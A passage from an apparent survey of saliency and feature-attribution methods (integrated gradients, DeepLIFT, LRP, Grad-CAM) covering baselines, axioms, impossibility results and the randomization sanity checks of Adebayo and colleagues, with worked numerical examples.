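The scores depend on the choice of a straight line as the path. At B, one could instead raise x1 to 1 first and then x2. The first step would produce the whole output, so the scores would be 1 and 0, and the opposite order would give 0 and 1. These paths satisfy every axiom in the list except symmetry. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always satisfies symmetry as well. Some averages over several paths, including the Shapley value, also satisfy all of the axioms. The axioms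 therefore allow at least two methods, which give different scores even for functions as simple as the smaller of two inputs.

Integrated gradients has helped to find a real fault in a network that predicts chemical activity. The method gave identical scores to several atoms in the same molecule, even though they were bonded to different atoms. Sundararajan and colleagues then examined the network's design and found that it did not fully combine information from neighbouring atoms. Because they confirmed the fault independently of the scores, this case is better evidence for the method than their map of a retina, where the highest scores fell on what looked like lesions.

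### When the methods agree

Ancona and colleagues found a common form for most of these methods. Each one multiplies the weights along every route from an input to the output, adds up the routes, and multiplies the result by the input or by its difference from the baseline. They differ in the factor they use at a nonlinear unit f, whose input is z now and z0 at the baseline:

- Gradient times input: the derivative f′(z).
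- LRP: the ratio f(z)/z.
- DeepLIFT with Rescale: the ratio [f(z) − f(z0)]/(z − z0).

For a ReLU, the LRP ratio f(z)/z equals the derivative, since both are 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is not. For a sigmoid, a smooth unit that outputs 0.5 when its input is 0, the ratio is about 50 at z = 0.01, while the derivative is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP maps of networks with such units concentrated the scores on a few inputs and were useless.

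If a network has no biases and its units output 0 for an input of 0, an all-zero baseline makes z0 zero everywhere, and DeepLIFT agrees with LRP. If the units are ReLUs, integrated gradients agree too. In that case, scaling the input down scales every activation by the same factor, so no ReLU switches on or off on the way to the baseline and the gradient stays constant. Differences between these methods in ReLU networks therefore come from the biases, which set the thresholds.

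Integrated gradients don't fit the common form because they average the gradient of the whole network rather than the slope of each unit. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) describes DeepLIFT with Rescale as integrated gradients applied one layer at a time. In experiments by Ancona and colleagues, the two methods usually agreed closely. They did not in a recurrent network for text, where some units multiply their inputs together and DeepLIFT with Rescale no longer satisfied completeness.

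The table gives the scores for the small network, where x1 and x2 always receive the same score. Methods that need a baseline use (0, 0). Complete scores would add up to 0.6 at A and 1 at B.

| Method | Score of each input at A | Score of each input at B | Do the scores add up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 | No |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.08 | No |
| Gradient with softplus, β = 1 | 0.60 | 0.27 | No |
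| Deconvolution | 0 | 0 | No |
| Guided backpropagation | 0 | 0 | No |
| Occlusion of one input | 0.3 | 0 | Only at A |
| Gradient times input | 0.3 | 0 | Only at A |
| LRP, basic rule | 0.3 | 0 | Only at A |
| Integrated gradients | 0.3 | 0.5 | Yes |
| DeepLIFT, either rule | 0.3 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Shapley value | 0.3 | 0.5 | Yes |

The network is linear between the origin and A, so every method that measures a contribution gives 0.3 at A. Ancona and colleagues prove that all the methods they compare give the same result on a linear model. The network is saturated at B, where only the methods that compare the input with the baseline give nonzero attributions.

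### Scores that add up

A method can satisfy the axioms without being faithful. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* presents the axioms as ensuring that a method accurately tracks what each feature contributes. Wang and colleagues consider them necessary but warn that they may not be enough to make an explanation meaningful. Completeness is the most intuitively appealing axiom, because accounting for the whole output seems to leave nothing out.

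Bach and colleagues themselves showed that requiring the scores to add up to the output guarantees little. For example, the linear model 3·x1 − 2·x2 outputs 1 at (1, 1). Dividing this output in proportion to the size of each term, ignoring its sign, gives scores of 0.6 and 0.4, which add up to 1. But this rule makes every input appear to support the model's decision, even x2, which lowers the output by 2.

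They preferred to give each input its own term plus an equal share of the bias. This gets the signs right in the example, where the scores are 3 and −2. But with a bias of 10, the scores would be 8 and 3, so x2 would again seem to support the output. An input with a weight of zero would receive 5. Measuring from a baseline removes this problem because the bias cancels out.

The other axioms exclude such rules, so a defender can reply that nobody relies on completeness alone. But even a division that satisfies all of them has only one number per input, too few to describe how inputs work together. Ancona and colleagues make this point with a property they call sensitivity-n, which requires the scores for every set of n inputs to add up to the change in output from setting those inputs to zero. At B, removing either input alone changes nothing, so sensitivity-1 requires both scores to be 0.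 Removing both lowers the output by 1, so sensitivity-2, which is completeness here, requires the scores to add up to 1, which is impossible if both are 0.

They also prove that none of the methods in their comparison satisfies sensitivity-n for every n unless the model behaves linearly. Completeness guarantees that the scores add up to the correct total when all the inputs return to the baseline together, but an input's score may be wrong about what would happen if only that input returned to the baseline.

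### What the baseline decides

Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and gradient times input all multiply by the difference between the input and a baseline (zero, for gradient times input). A pixel that equals its baseline value therefore gets a score of zero however the model uses it, as every black pixel does when the baseline is black.

Suppose that a model detects a dark pupil in a white eye. Let x1 be the brightness of the white of the eye and x2 the brightness of the pupil, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and let the output be x1 − x2. For an eye with x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, the output is 1. The model is linear, so all the methods that use a baseline agree:

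| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Score of the white of the eye | Score of the pupil |
|---|---|---|---|
| All black | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| All grey (0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All white | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and gives a model output near zero. All three of these images qualify. The researchers prefer black for photographs, partly because it may give cleaner pictures of edges, but they acknowledge that an image of random noise would also contain no objects. Cleaner edges could make a map more plausible without making it more faithful to the model.

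A baseline can produce an output near zero without being neutral. They note that someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope so that its score for "elephant" is zero. If this photograph were the baseline, the scores explaining an elephant picture would partly reflect the microscope. For text, they replace each word's numerical code with a list of zeros, which corresponds to no actual word.

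Changing the baseline can even reverse a score's sign. At A in the small network, the inputs get 0.3 each relative to (0, 0). Relative to (1, 1), where the output is 1, they get −0.2 each. Both answers are reasonable, because there is more evidence at A than at the first baseline and less than at the second. The choice of baseline determines whether the scores explain why the output is 0.6 rather than 0 or why it is 0.6 rather than 1.

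Koenen and Wright describe a version of integrated gradients that, like DeepSHAP, averages over many baselines, such as the training data. If we average over only (0, 0) and (1, 1), each input at A gets 0.05. These scores correctly add up to 0.1, the difference between the output and the average output at the two baselines, but they obscure the two comparisons that produced them.

Anyone who wants to use these methods faithfully therefore has to state the baseline and justify it. This is easier for a loan decision, where the lender can compare a refused applicant with one who just qualified, than for a photograph, where it is less clear what the absence of a dog should look like.

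### Shifting the inputs

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, argued that a saliency map should not change when a model receives the same information encoded differently. They compared two networks. The first takes an input x, and the second takes x + m, where m is a fixed vector. To cancel this shift, the second network's first layer uses biases b − w·m instead of b, where w is the layer's weights. The networks are otherwise identical, so they give the same output for the same image.

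A linear model makes the effect easy to see. Let the first model code black as 0 and white as 1, with the output 2·x1 + 3·x2. The second codes black as −1 and white as 0, with the output 2·u1 + 3·u2 + 5. For an image with one white pixel and one black pixel:

| Model | Input | Output | Gradient | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | 2 | (2, 3) | (2, 0) |
| Second | (0, −1) | 2 | (2, 3) | (0, −3) |

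The two models have the same gradients, but multiplying by the input makes the white pixel matter in the first model and the black one in the second. Integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline give the same scores as gradient times input.

Kindermans and colleagues ran this experiment on a network for handwritten digits. The maps from gradient times input, from LRP and from integrated gradients with a zero baseline all changed. The researchers could also choose the offset m to produce a particular map. For one digit image, they calculated an offset that made the shifted input times the gradient look like a drawing of a cat. They then limited the offset so that the digit remained visible, and the map still showed a cat.

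The obvious reply is that the baseline should shift with the data. In the second model, black is (−1, −1), not (0, 0). From that baseline, the scores are 2·(0 + 1) = 2 and 3·(−1 + 1) = 0, just as in the first model. Kindermans and colleagues confirmed that a uniform shift like this one leaves integrated gradients unchanged if the baseline is an image filled with the lowest pixel value in the data. That baseline failed when the offset was a picture, because a uniform image cannot match an offset that varies across pixels. Adding the same picture to the baseline would have restored the original map. Kindermans and colleagues note that normalizing the data first to remove the offset would also have restored it.

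This reply answers the argument about shifts, but it also means that the model alone doesn't determine the map. The number 0 has no special meaning in a network whose biases can compensate for any offset, so someone has to know that −1 means black. Kindermans and colleagues point out that a viewer would notice a cat in the map of a digit, but a similar distortion would be harder to detect in a model for sound or text.

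They also warn that normalization will not work for every transformation, and integrated gradients can change even when the baseline is transformed correctly. For the output x1·x2 at (1, 1), with baseline (0, 0), each input gets 0.5. If the first input is instead stored as its square, u1 = x1², and the model takes the square root, the output becomes √u1·x2. The input and baseline are still (1, 1) and (0, 0), but the scores change to 1/3 and 2/3, because a straight path in the new encoding is a curve in the old one. The Shapley value stays at 0.5 for each input, since it uses only the inputs' baseline and actual values.

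Passing the shift test proves little, because guided backpropagation passes it even though its maps barely depend on the class. It passes because its backward rule depends on the weights and on which units are active, and the offset changes neither.

### What complete scores can't reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that inferring the effect of changing a feature from its score can be no better than guessing if the method is complete and linear, as integrated gradients and SHAP are. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's score depends only on its own function. Many people make such inferences, reading a positive score as a sign that increasing the feature would increase the output, and a score of zero as a sign that the feature has no effect. The paper cites a study of clinical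 trials by Ruishan Liu and colleagues, which took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

The theorem assumes that the baseline, or some of the data that serve as the baseline, lies outside the neighbourhood of the input that the user is asking about. It also assumes that the model could be any function in a rich class, including functions that have a given shape inside the neighbourhood and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions.

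The proof depends on the freedom to change the model between the neighbourhood and the baseline. With one feature, completeness alone fixes the score as the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. Consider four models of this kind, made of straight pieces between the points shown, with the input at 1, the baseline at 0 and a neighbourhood from 0.8 to 1.2:

| Output at 0 | Output at 0.8 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.2 | Behaviour near the input | Score |
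|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | Rising | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Flat | 1 |
| 0 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 | Falling | 1 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | Rising | 0 |

The first three models have the same score but behave differently near the input, while the first and last have different scores but behave identically there. A user who answers "rising" with some fixed probability when the score is 1 will give that answer equally often for the rising model and the falling one, so changing the probability to be right more often about one model makes the user wrong more often about the other. Linearity extends the argument to models with more features, because a model that ignores the extra features reduces to this case.

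The theorem limits what a user can infer from the scores of methods that satisfy two popular conditions. Sarpong and Commey inaccurately summarize it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable conditions at once.

Its guarantee also covers only the worst case. Trained networks may be simpler than the ones in the proof, and the scores may be informative for them. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. They used each method's scores to infer whether raising or lowering a single feature by up to 10% of its range would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a linear model to the network's outputs around the input, sometimes did much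 better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

The results for tabular data are more informative than those for images, because the researchers tested single pixels in the images, while people usually look for whole regions in a saliency map. A method could be useless for individual pixels and still mark the right region, and this experiment would not detect that.

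The theorem leaves several ways out:

- In a linear model, all these methods recover the behaviour exactly.
- For sufficiently small changes, the gradient always distinguishes a model that responds to a feature from one that doesn't.
- A user can skip the scores and run the model on changed inputs.

Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many times a user must run the model. Suppose the output never changes faster than the input, and a user wants to detect a change of more than 0.01 in the output when one feature changes by up to 0.05. Each random trial has at least a 40% chance of finding it, and five trials have about a 92% chance. For ten pixels that can vary together, the chance per trial falls to about 0.4^10, or one in 10,000, and the user needs roughly 20,000 trials to reach 90%. The method always works, but it soon requires too many trials unless the user has some idea of which changes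 to try.

Each score in the table correctly gives the difference from the baseline, and a defender of integrated gradients can fairly object that the method was never meant to describe the model's behaviour near the input. The theorem refutes only the inference from the scores to that behaviour. But without this inference, complete scores lose much of their practical appeal. An applicant who learns that income contributed −0.2 relative to an average borrower still doesn't know whether a higher income would help.

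### Disagreement between methods

Tessa Han, Suraj Srinivas and Himabindu Lakkaraju explain the differences another way, by treating attributions as simple models that approximate the network over some neighbourhood of the input. For the small network, a linear function fitted to y very close to B has both slopes equal to 0, like the gradient. Fitting it to B and the two points where one input is zero also gives slopes of 0, because y is 1 at all three. Adding the origin to these points raises both slopes to 0.5, the score from integrated gradients. Each fit is correct for the points it used.

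On this view, it makes sense to ask which method is right only after choosing a neighbourhood. Bilodeau and colleagues describe a further result by Han and her co-authors that for any method that perturbs the input, there is some neighbourhood where its scores fail to match the model, so no method is safe for every purpose.

In practice, the methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey report that when Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 means that both explanations rank the inputs in the same order, and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. The methods may measure different things, so their disagreement doesn't show that any of them is unfaithful. But a lender or developer who never states what the explanation should measure can choose whichever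 map is most convenient.

Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and they want studies to report those assumptions using a checklist. They also say the question of which explanation is correct is usually ill-posed, because the answer depends on which axioms one prefers. The advice to report assumptions is sound, but the second claim overstates the importance of axioms. A loan applicant who asks whether paying off a debt would reverse a refusal has a well-posed question, and running the model with the debt removed answers it whatever axioms the applicant prefers. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly recommend defining the task first and then finding a method that solves it.

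*The Attribution Impossibility*, a 2026 preprint, argues that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. (A ranking has no numbers to add up, so completeness here has to mean that it orders every pair of features.) The argument requires only that there are equally good models that rely on different features, as with the two wolf classifiers, where one uses the snow and the other the muzzle. Ranking the features faithfully for each model puts snow first for one and the muzzle first for the other, so the ranking is not stable across models. A single ranking for both models is unfaithful to at least one of them, unless it leaves the two features unranked and is therefore incomplete.

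The preprint includes a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. This makes an error in the logic unlikely, but a computer can't check whether the definitions capture what people want from an explanation. For a map of one decision, stability between separately trained models seems the easiest of the three to give up, because two classifiers that rely on different evidence should have different maps.

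## Testing whether a map depends on what the model learned

The axioms restrict how a method may divide up a model's output, but they don't show whether the resulting map depends on what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) examined this with two randomization tests. In the first, they replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers. In the second, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels. Each time, they compared the saliency maps with those of the properly trained network.

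The project began with a short workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), which claimed more broadly that networks with random weights give explanations similar to those of trained networks. Two of the three researchers who developed integrated gradients objected, and the full study distinguishes more carefully between methods.

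### Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced two of the methods in the study. Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, traces the class score back to the last convolutional layer rather than to the pixels. The feature maps in that layer respond to complex things such as parts of objects but still record where those things are in the image. The fully connected layers above lose this spatial information.

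The method first gives each feature map A(k) a weight, which is the average derivative of the class's logit S(c) over all Z positions in that feature map:

α(k) = (1/Z) · [sum of ∂S(c)/∂A(k) over all positions]

It then adds up the weighted feature maps and turns negative totals into zero:

Grad-CAM = max(0, α(1)·A(1) + α(2)·A(2) + ...)

Suppose a photograph has a dog at the top left and a cat at the bottom right. One feature map has the value 4 at the top left and 0 elsewhere, and another has the value 3 at the bottom right and 0 elsewhere. If the weights for "dog" are 0.5 and −1, the weighted sum is 2 at the top left and −3 at the bottom right. If the weights for "cat" are −0.5 and 1, the sums are −2 and 3. Selvaraju and colleagues discard the negative sums, so the "dog" map highlights only the top left and the "cat" map only the bottom right. They do this because they want the evidence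 for one class, and negative values probably belong to other objects. Without this step, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the chosen class.

The Grad-CAM map is coarse, with only 14 by 14 positions in VGG-16. That is enough to show that the network relied on the cat, but not why it chose "tiger cat" over another kind. For finer detail, Selvaraju and colleagues enlarge the map to the size of the photograph and multiply it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map. In their example, the product, which they call Guided Grad-CAM, shows the cat's stripes and leaves out the dog. They knew that guided backpropagation gives nearly identical maps for different classes, and they relied on Grad-CAM to supply the class information.

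### Replacing the weights with random numbers

Adebayo and colleagues ran their main experiment on Inception v3, a large network trained on ImageNet. The correct class is among its five highest-scoring classes for 93.9% of test images. They replaced the weights of the layer that produces the logits with random numbers, then did the same to each block of layers below it in turn, down to the layer that reads the pixels. They recomputed the maps after each of the 17 phases. This procedure, which they call cascading randomization, eventually removes everything the network has learned.

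In a second version, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others as trained. This isolates how much a map depends on each layer. A map might stay the same when the top layers are randomized because it depends only on the bottom ones, or the reverse.

They also tested smaller networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, on MNIST and on Fashion MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothes. They drew the random weights from a normal distribution with its extreme values cut off, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

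The gradient of a linear model w1·x1 + w2·x2 is (w1, w2), so any change to the weights changes the map. In a deep network, one can't tell from the formula whether changing the weights will change the map.

### Measuring how much a map changed

Two maps can be alike in one respect and different in another, so Adebayo and colleagues used four measures of similarity:

- Rank correlation with signs. This compares the order of the scores from the most negative to the most positive.
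- Rank correlation of absolute values. This compares the order of the scores by size, whether they count for or against the class.
- Structural similarity (SSIM). This compares small windows of the two maps, here five pixels wide, by their average brightness, their contrast and the pattern within them.
- Correlation of histograms of gradients. This records the directions in which brightness changes within each block of 16 by 16 pixels and correlates the records for the two maps. The "gradients" here are changes in brightness across the picture, not derivatives of the network.

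The rank correlation between two maps can differ sharply depending on whether the scores keep their signs. Suppose that four pixels have scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in one map and 4, −3, −2 and 1 in another. The absolute values are identical, so their rank correlation is 1. With the signs kept, it is 0.2. A picture that shows only the size of each score, as many saliency maps do, would look the same for both.

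To check whether high similarity scores could arise by chance, Adebayo and colleagues compared maps of 50 photographs with random noise. The average similarity was within 0.005 of zero on every measure, so noise doesn't produce high scores. However, this check doesn't show how similar two maps would be if they shared only the photograph, which turned out to be the more useful comparison for some methods.

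### Which maps changed

The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as Adebayo and colleagues randomized more of the network's weights. The guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed the same no matter how much of the network they randomized, for every network and dataset in the study. They also show an example with a network trained to estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the child's skeleton. The guided backpropagation map for the trained network is virtually indistinguishable from the one for a network with random weights.

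Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave a mixed result. In the main illustration, a photograph of a junco (a small American songbird), the bird's shape remains visible in these maps after several blocks have been given random weights. The rank correlation of absolute values, SSIM and the histogram measure all reflect this similarity to the original maps. But randomization scrambles the signs of the scores, so the rank correlation with signs falls to zero almost as soon as the top layers are random.

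The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) counts the bird illustration as a pass for SmoothGrad, but notes that the map ends up looking like the output of a noisy edge detector instead of dissolving into noise.

| Method | Map after randomization | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes | Pass |
| SmoothGrad | Changes, but edges remain | Pass, according to the textbook |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Pass |
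| Integrated gradients | Object stays visible, signs are scrambled | Mixed |
| Gradient times input | Object stays visible, signs are scrambled | Mixed |
| Guided backpropagation | Does not change | Fail |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Does not change | Fail |

Randomizing one layer at a time gave much the same results. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps remained almost unchanged whichever layer was randomized, and integrated gradients and gradient times input maps still showed the shape of the input.

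The measurements support some rows of the table better than others. On Inception v3, the curves for gradient times input and integrated gradients coincide with the gradient's when the rank correlation keeps the signs. By that measure, these two methods do as well as the gradient, although their result is mixed and the gradient passes. By SSIM, Grad-CAM stays about as similar to its original as guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM do, although it passes and they fail. A likely reason is that Grad-CAM maps are smooth enlargements of a coarse grid, so small windows in two of them can look alike even if the bright region has moved. Grad-CAM's pass therefore depends on the choice of measure, and partly on looking at the maps.

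The failure of Guided Grad-CAM is also puzzling. The method multiplies guided backpropagation by Grad-CAM, so the product should change when the Grad-CAM map does. In the peer reviews that NIPS published on its page for *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), one reviewer noticed that the Guided Grad-CAM maps in the submitted draft looked identical to the guided backpropagation maps, even in a corner where Grad-CAM gave a score of zero and the product should have been zero. The reviewer suspected a mistake, but the final paper still reports that Guided Grad-CAM doesn't change. This result deserves less confidence than the one for guided backpropagation, which agrees with the theory of image recovery by Nie and colleagues.

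### Training on shuffled labels

In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues assigned the labels of the training images at random, so a picture of a 7 might be labeled 2. A large enough network can still learn such labels, but only by memorizing which image has which label. They trained networks on this data until accuracy on the training images exceeded 95%, though the networks did no better than guessing on new images. They then compared these networks' saliency maps with those of networks of the same design trained on the true labels.

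A network trained on shuffled labels has learned something, unlike a network with random weights, but it has not learned how images relate to their true classes. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of medical scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If the map for a scan is the same whether the network was trained on these diagnoses or on the correct ones, the map does not explain how the scan relates to the correct diagnosis.

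On MNIST, the gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps became more fragmented. The guided backpropagation maps also changed visibly this time. But for a handwritten 0, the map for the shuffled network still gave positive scores to most of the digit, so a viewer could easily accept it as an explanation. In the maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input, many of the signs changed again, but the shape of the digit remained. Adebayo and colleagues think an analyst who only looked at these maps could mistake them for explanations of a working classifier.

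This second test is harder to interpret than the first. Another NIPS reviewer pointed out that the features that help a network recognize a digit may also help it memorize the image. A faithful map would then mark some of the same strokes for both networks.

### Multiplying by the image

Gradient times input and integrated gradients keep the bird visible because they multiply by the input image, which contains the bird. Adebayo and colleagues isolated this effect by leaving out the network. They took photographs from ImageNet, multiplied each by two different lists of random numbers, and compared the products. The products remained similar even when the random numbers were very different. The researchers conclude that where gradients look like noise, as they often do, methods that approximate the product of gradient and input could mostly be returning the input.

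To see why, suppose a bright pixel has value 1, a dim one has value 0.1, and each is multiplied by its own random number between −1 and 1. The bright pixel gets the larger score in absolute value unless its random number is less than a tenth the size of the other, which happens only 5% of the time. Two independent random maps will therefore both give the bright pixel the larger absolute score about 90% of the time. With signs included, the bright pixel's score is higher than the dim pixel's only half the time. In the experiments, the picture likewise remained while the signs of the scores changed.

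A linear model gives the same result exactly. If f(x) = w · x, the gradient is w everywhere, and integrated gradients with baseline x′ give

IG = (x − x′) · w

with the multiplication done separately for each pixel. If the weights are random, the gradient map is noise, whereas integrated gradients give a noisy version of the photograph. In their derivation, Adebayo and colleagues print this formula with an extra factor of one half, because they put α·w inside the integral where the derivative is simply w. Completeness exposes the slip. For 2·x1 + 3·x2 at (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), the output is 5. The correct scores of 2 and 3 account for all of it, but the printed formula gives 1 and 1.5. The mistake doesn't affect their argument, since halving every score leaves the picture the same.

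Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, the reply to the workshop paper, showed how far the multiplication can distort a measurement. For handwritten digits, Adebayo and colleagues had found that the rank correlation between integrated gradients before and after randomization stayed near 1. They had used absolute values and a black baseline, so every black pixel scored zero in every map, and nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. These shared zeros are enough to produce a high correlation. If a share z of the pixels is zero in both maps and the other scores are independent random positive numbers, the rank correlation works out at about

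3z / [3z + (1 − z)²]

This correlation is 0.86 when half the pixels are zero and 0.98 when 80% are. A correlation near 1 was therefore inevitable, even for two networks with nothing in common.

Sundararajan and Taly repeated the experiment on 50 digits and compared the scores in three ways:

| Comparison of integrated gradients before and after randomization | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Absolute values, all pixels | About 1 |
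| Absolute values, only pixels that are not black | About 0.4 |
| Scores with their signs, all pixels | About 0 |

The 0.4 in the second row still looks like a partial failure, so they calculated what correlation to expect if the weights had no influence at all. They multiplied the digits by pairs of random vectors and compared the products, again leaving out the black pixels. The average correlation was 0.424, so the maps from the original and random networks were no more alike than two products of the same image with random numbers. On these digits, randomization left the image in the map but removed the part that came from the network's weights.

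The full study included correlations with signs, and they confirmed that the signs are scrambled. Researchers still dispute how much this helps someone looking at a map. Sundararajan and Taly blame the display. They recommend showing positive and negative scores separately, because parts of the strokes in an 8 then visibly change sign as the network's weights are randomized. They also note that the sum of the scores shrinks as the randomized network's logit for the original class drops, but the usual rescaling of each map to the full range of brightness hides this. Adebayo and colleagues reply that viewers usually can't see such a total anyway. They also drew maps with separate colours for positive and negative scores, and still found the shape of the input clearly visible.

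Neither side measured what viewers conclude from the maps, and Sundararajan and Taly say this question needs more work. They argue that the workshop paper had not shown integrated gradients to be untrustworthy, but they do not claim that the method is trustworthy.

### Edges that need no learning

Guided backpropagation doesn't multiply by the image, so that multiplication can't explain why it fails. Like Nie and colleagues, Adebayo and colleagues compared the method with an edge detector, which has no training data and no model of any class. They placed the detector's output for photographs of a junco, a corn cob and a terrier beside saliency maps for Inception v3. The maps looked strikingly similar to the detector's output, and those from guided backpropagation and its variants were the closest. They also blanked out everything in a photograph except its edges, and the resulting guided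 backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps looked much like those for the original.

An edge detector's picture of a junco highlights the bird's outline, beak and eye, and would be the same whatever the network answered. Yet someone who knows that the network answered "junco" can easily take the picture as the reason for the answer. Adebayo and colleagues describe this as a risk of confirmation bias.

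They also examined how edges can get into a map without any learning. Their example is a network with a single three-by-three filter. It applies the filter at every position in the image, passes each response through a ReLU and adds up the results. The gradient for a pixel is then

[sum of the weights applied to that pixel by the windows whose ReLU is active]

where a window is the patch of pixels that the filter covers at one position. In a uniform area, the filter gives the same response at every position, so either all the windows are active or none are, and every pixel has the same gradient. Near an edge, some windows switch on or off, and the gradient changes.

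A single row of pixels and a filter with three weights are enough to see this. Here the row falls from a brightness of 1 to 0.2 in the middle, and continues unchanged on both sides:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Gradient with filter (−2, 1, 2) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient with filter (−1, 3, −1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

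With the first filter, for instance, the window centred on the fourth pixel gives −2 + 1 + 0.4 = −0.6, so its ReLU is off, as is the ReLU for the window centred on the fifth. The pixels these windows cover lose part of their sum, so their gradients differ from the constant value of 1. The second filter has quite different weights but produces a mark in the same place, although neither filter has learned anything. A filter can also fail to mark an edge. If the row rose from 0.2 to 1 instead, every window of the first filter would stay active and the gradient would be 1 throughout.

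Adebayo and colleagues tentatively suggest that something similar happens when many convolutional layers follow one another. One of the NIPS reviewers found the argument loose, because the maps in the paper also include parts of the bird that are not edges. Another objected that a network with one convolutional layer is a kind of edge detector, so a map that marks edges may be the right explanation of it. The second objection is sound for this example, because the gradients in the table correctly describe how the output responds to each pixel. But the example does show that a map can trace the outlines in an image when the filter has learned nothing about them, so a neat outline is not evidence of learning.

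The design of a convolutional network can preserve a great deal of useful information about an image even when the weights are random. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio classified MNIST digits with an error of only about 2% using features from a small convolutional network with random weights, a result Adebayo and colleagues cite in the workshop paper. A map that doesn't depend on the weights may still depend on the network's design, and Adebayo and colleagues accept that such a map can be useful for tasks where only the design matters.

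Selvaraju and colleagues had earlier reported a result in favour of Guided Grad-CAM: its maps helped untrained people tell a stronger network from a weaker one when both had made the same predictions. The maps therefore could not have depended only on the photograph. But two networks with different designs could produce different maps even if the maps were insensitive to the learned weights, which may help to reconcile this result with Guided Grad-CAM's failure.

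### What a failure rules out

Every explanation method has invariances, which are changes to the model or the data that leave the map the same. Adebayo and colleagues argue that an invariance is a reason to reject a method only when it conflicts with the task. Someone looking for a fault in a trained network needs a map that depends on the learned weights. If guided backpropagation gives the same map when those weights are replaced with random ones, it can't reveal that the learned weights are wrong. For the same reason, Adebayo and colleagues consider methods that fail their tests unsuitable for finding unusual examples in the data or for explaining the relationship a network has learned between images and labels. The same invariance would not matter to someone who wanted a clear drawing of the objects in a photograph.

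They describe the study as a step towards more rigorous evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods", and they don't recommend any method for general use, although one reviewer had asked them to. In the slides of a later talk, *Sanity Checks for 'Saliency' Maps*, Adebayo adds that the checks can't show whether a method is good, only whether it is invariant. His open questions include how to choose among the methods that pass and whether developers can use them to find faults.

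Researchers nevertheless often report the test when they introduce a new method. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies it to a newer type of image network that splits an image into patches and combines information across them. The paper describes randomizing the layers from the top down, as in the original study, and measuring the similarity of the maps by both rank correlation and ordinary correlation of the scores. Randomizing the classification layer lowered the rank correlation more steeply than the ordinary correlation. Once all the blocks were random, the example maps looked very different from the originals.

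## What passing or failing a randomization test shows

The case for rejecting a saliency method that fails a randomization test has three premises:

1. A faithful map depends on the parameters that the model has learned.
2. Randomizing the parameters destroys what the model has learned.
3. The measure of similarity registers the change that should follow in the map.

If all three premises hold, a map that stays similar after randomization is not faithful. The test's main critics accept the first premise in general but dispute what it implies for a particular image. They also challenge the other two premises.

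### When two models should have similar maps

Two different models can have the same correct map for some images. For example, the models 2·x1 + 3·x2 and 2·x1 − 3·x2 use x2 in opposite ways, but at (1, 0) the contributions relative to a baseline of (0, 0) are 2 and 0 in both. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the usual test images have a similar effect. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a map that marks the digit may be correct both for a trained network and for a random one that represents the image well. ImageNet photographs, which often show a single centred object, may cause the same problem.

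They describe the test with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. The image and the model both affect the map, and the task (the images and labels to be learned) affects both the trained model and the choice of test images. Yona and Greenfeld therefore average the change in the map over several tasks:

Λ(x) = sum over tasks t of [S(x; M(t)) − S(x; M′)] · P(t | x)

where S is the map for image x, M(t) is a network trained on task t, M′ is a random network, and P(t | x) is the probability of the task given the image. They call the task a confounder, which isn't quite right, because the experimenter shows the same image to both networks. The task matters because it determines how different the two correct maps should be.

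They then designed tasks on which the correct maps should differ clearly:
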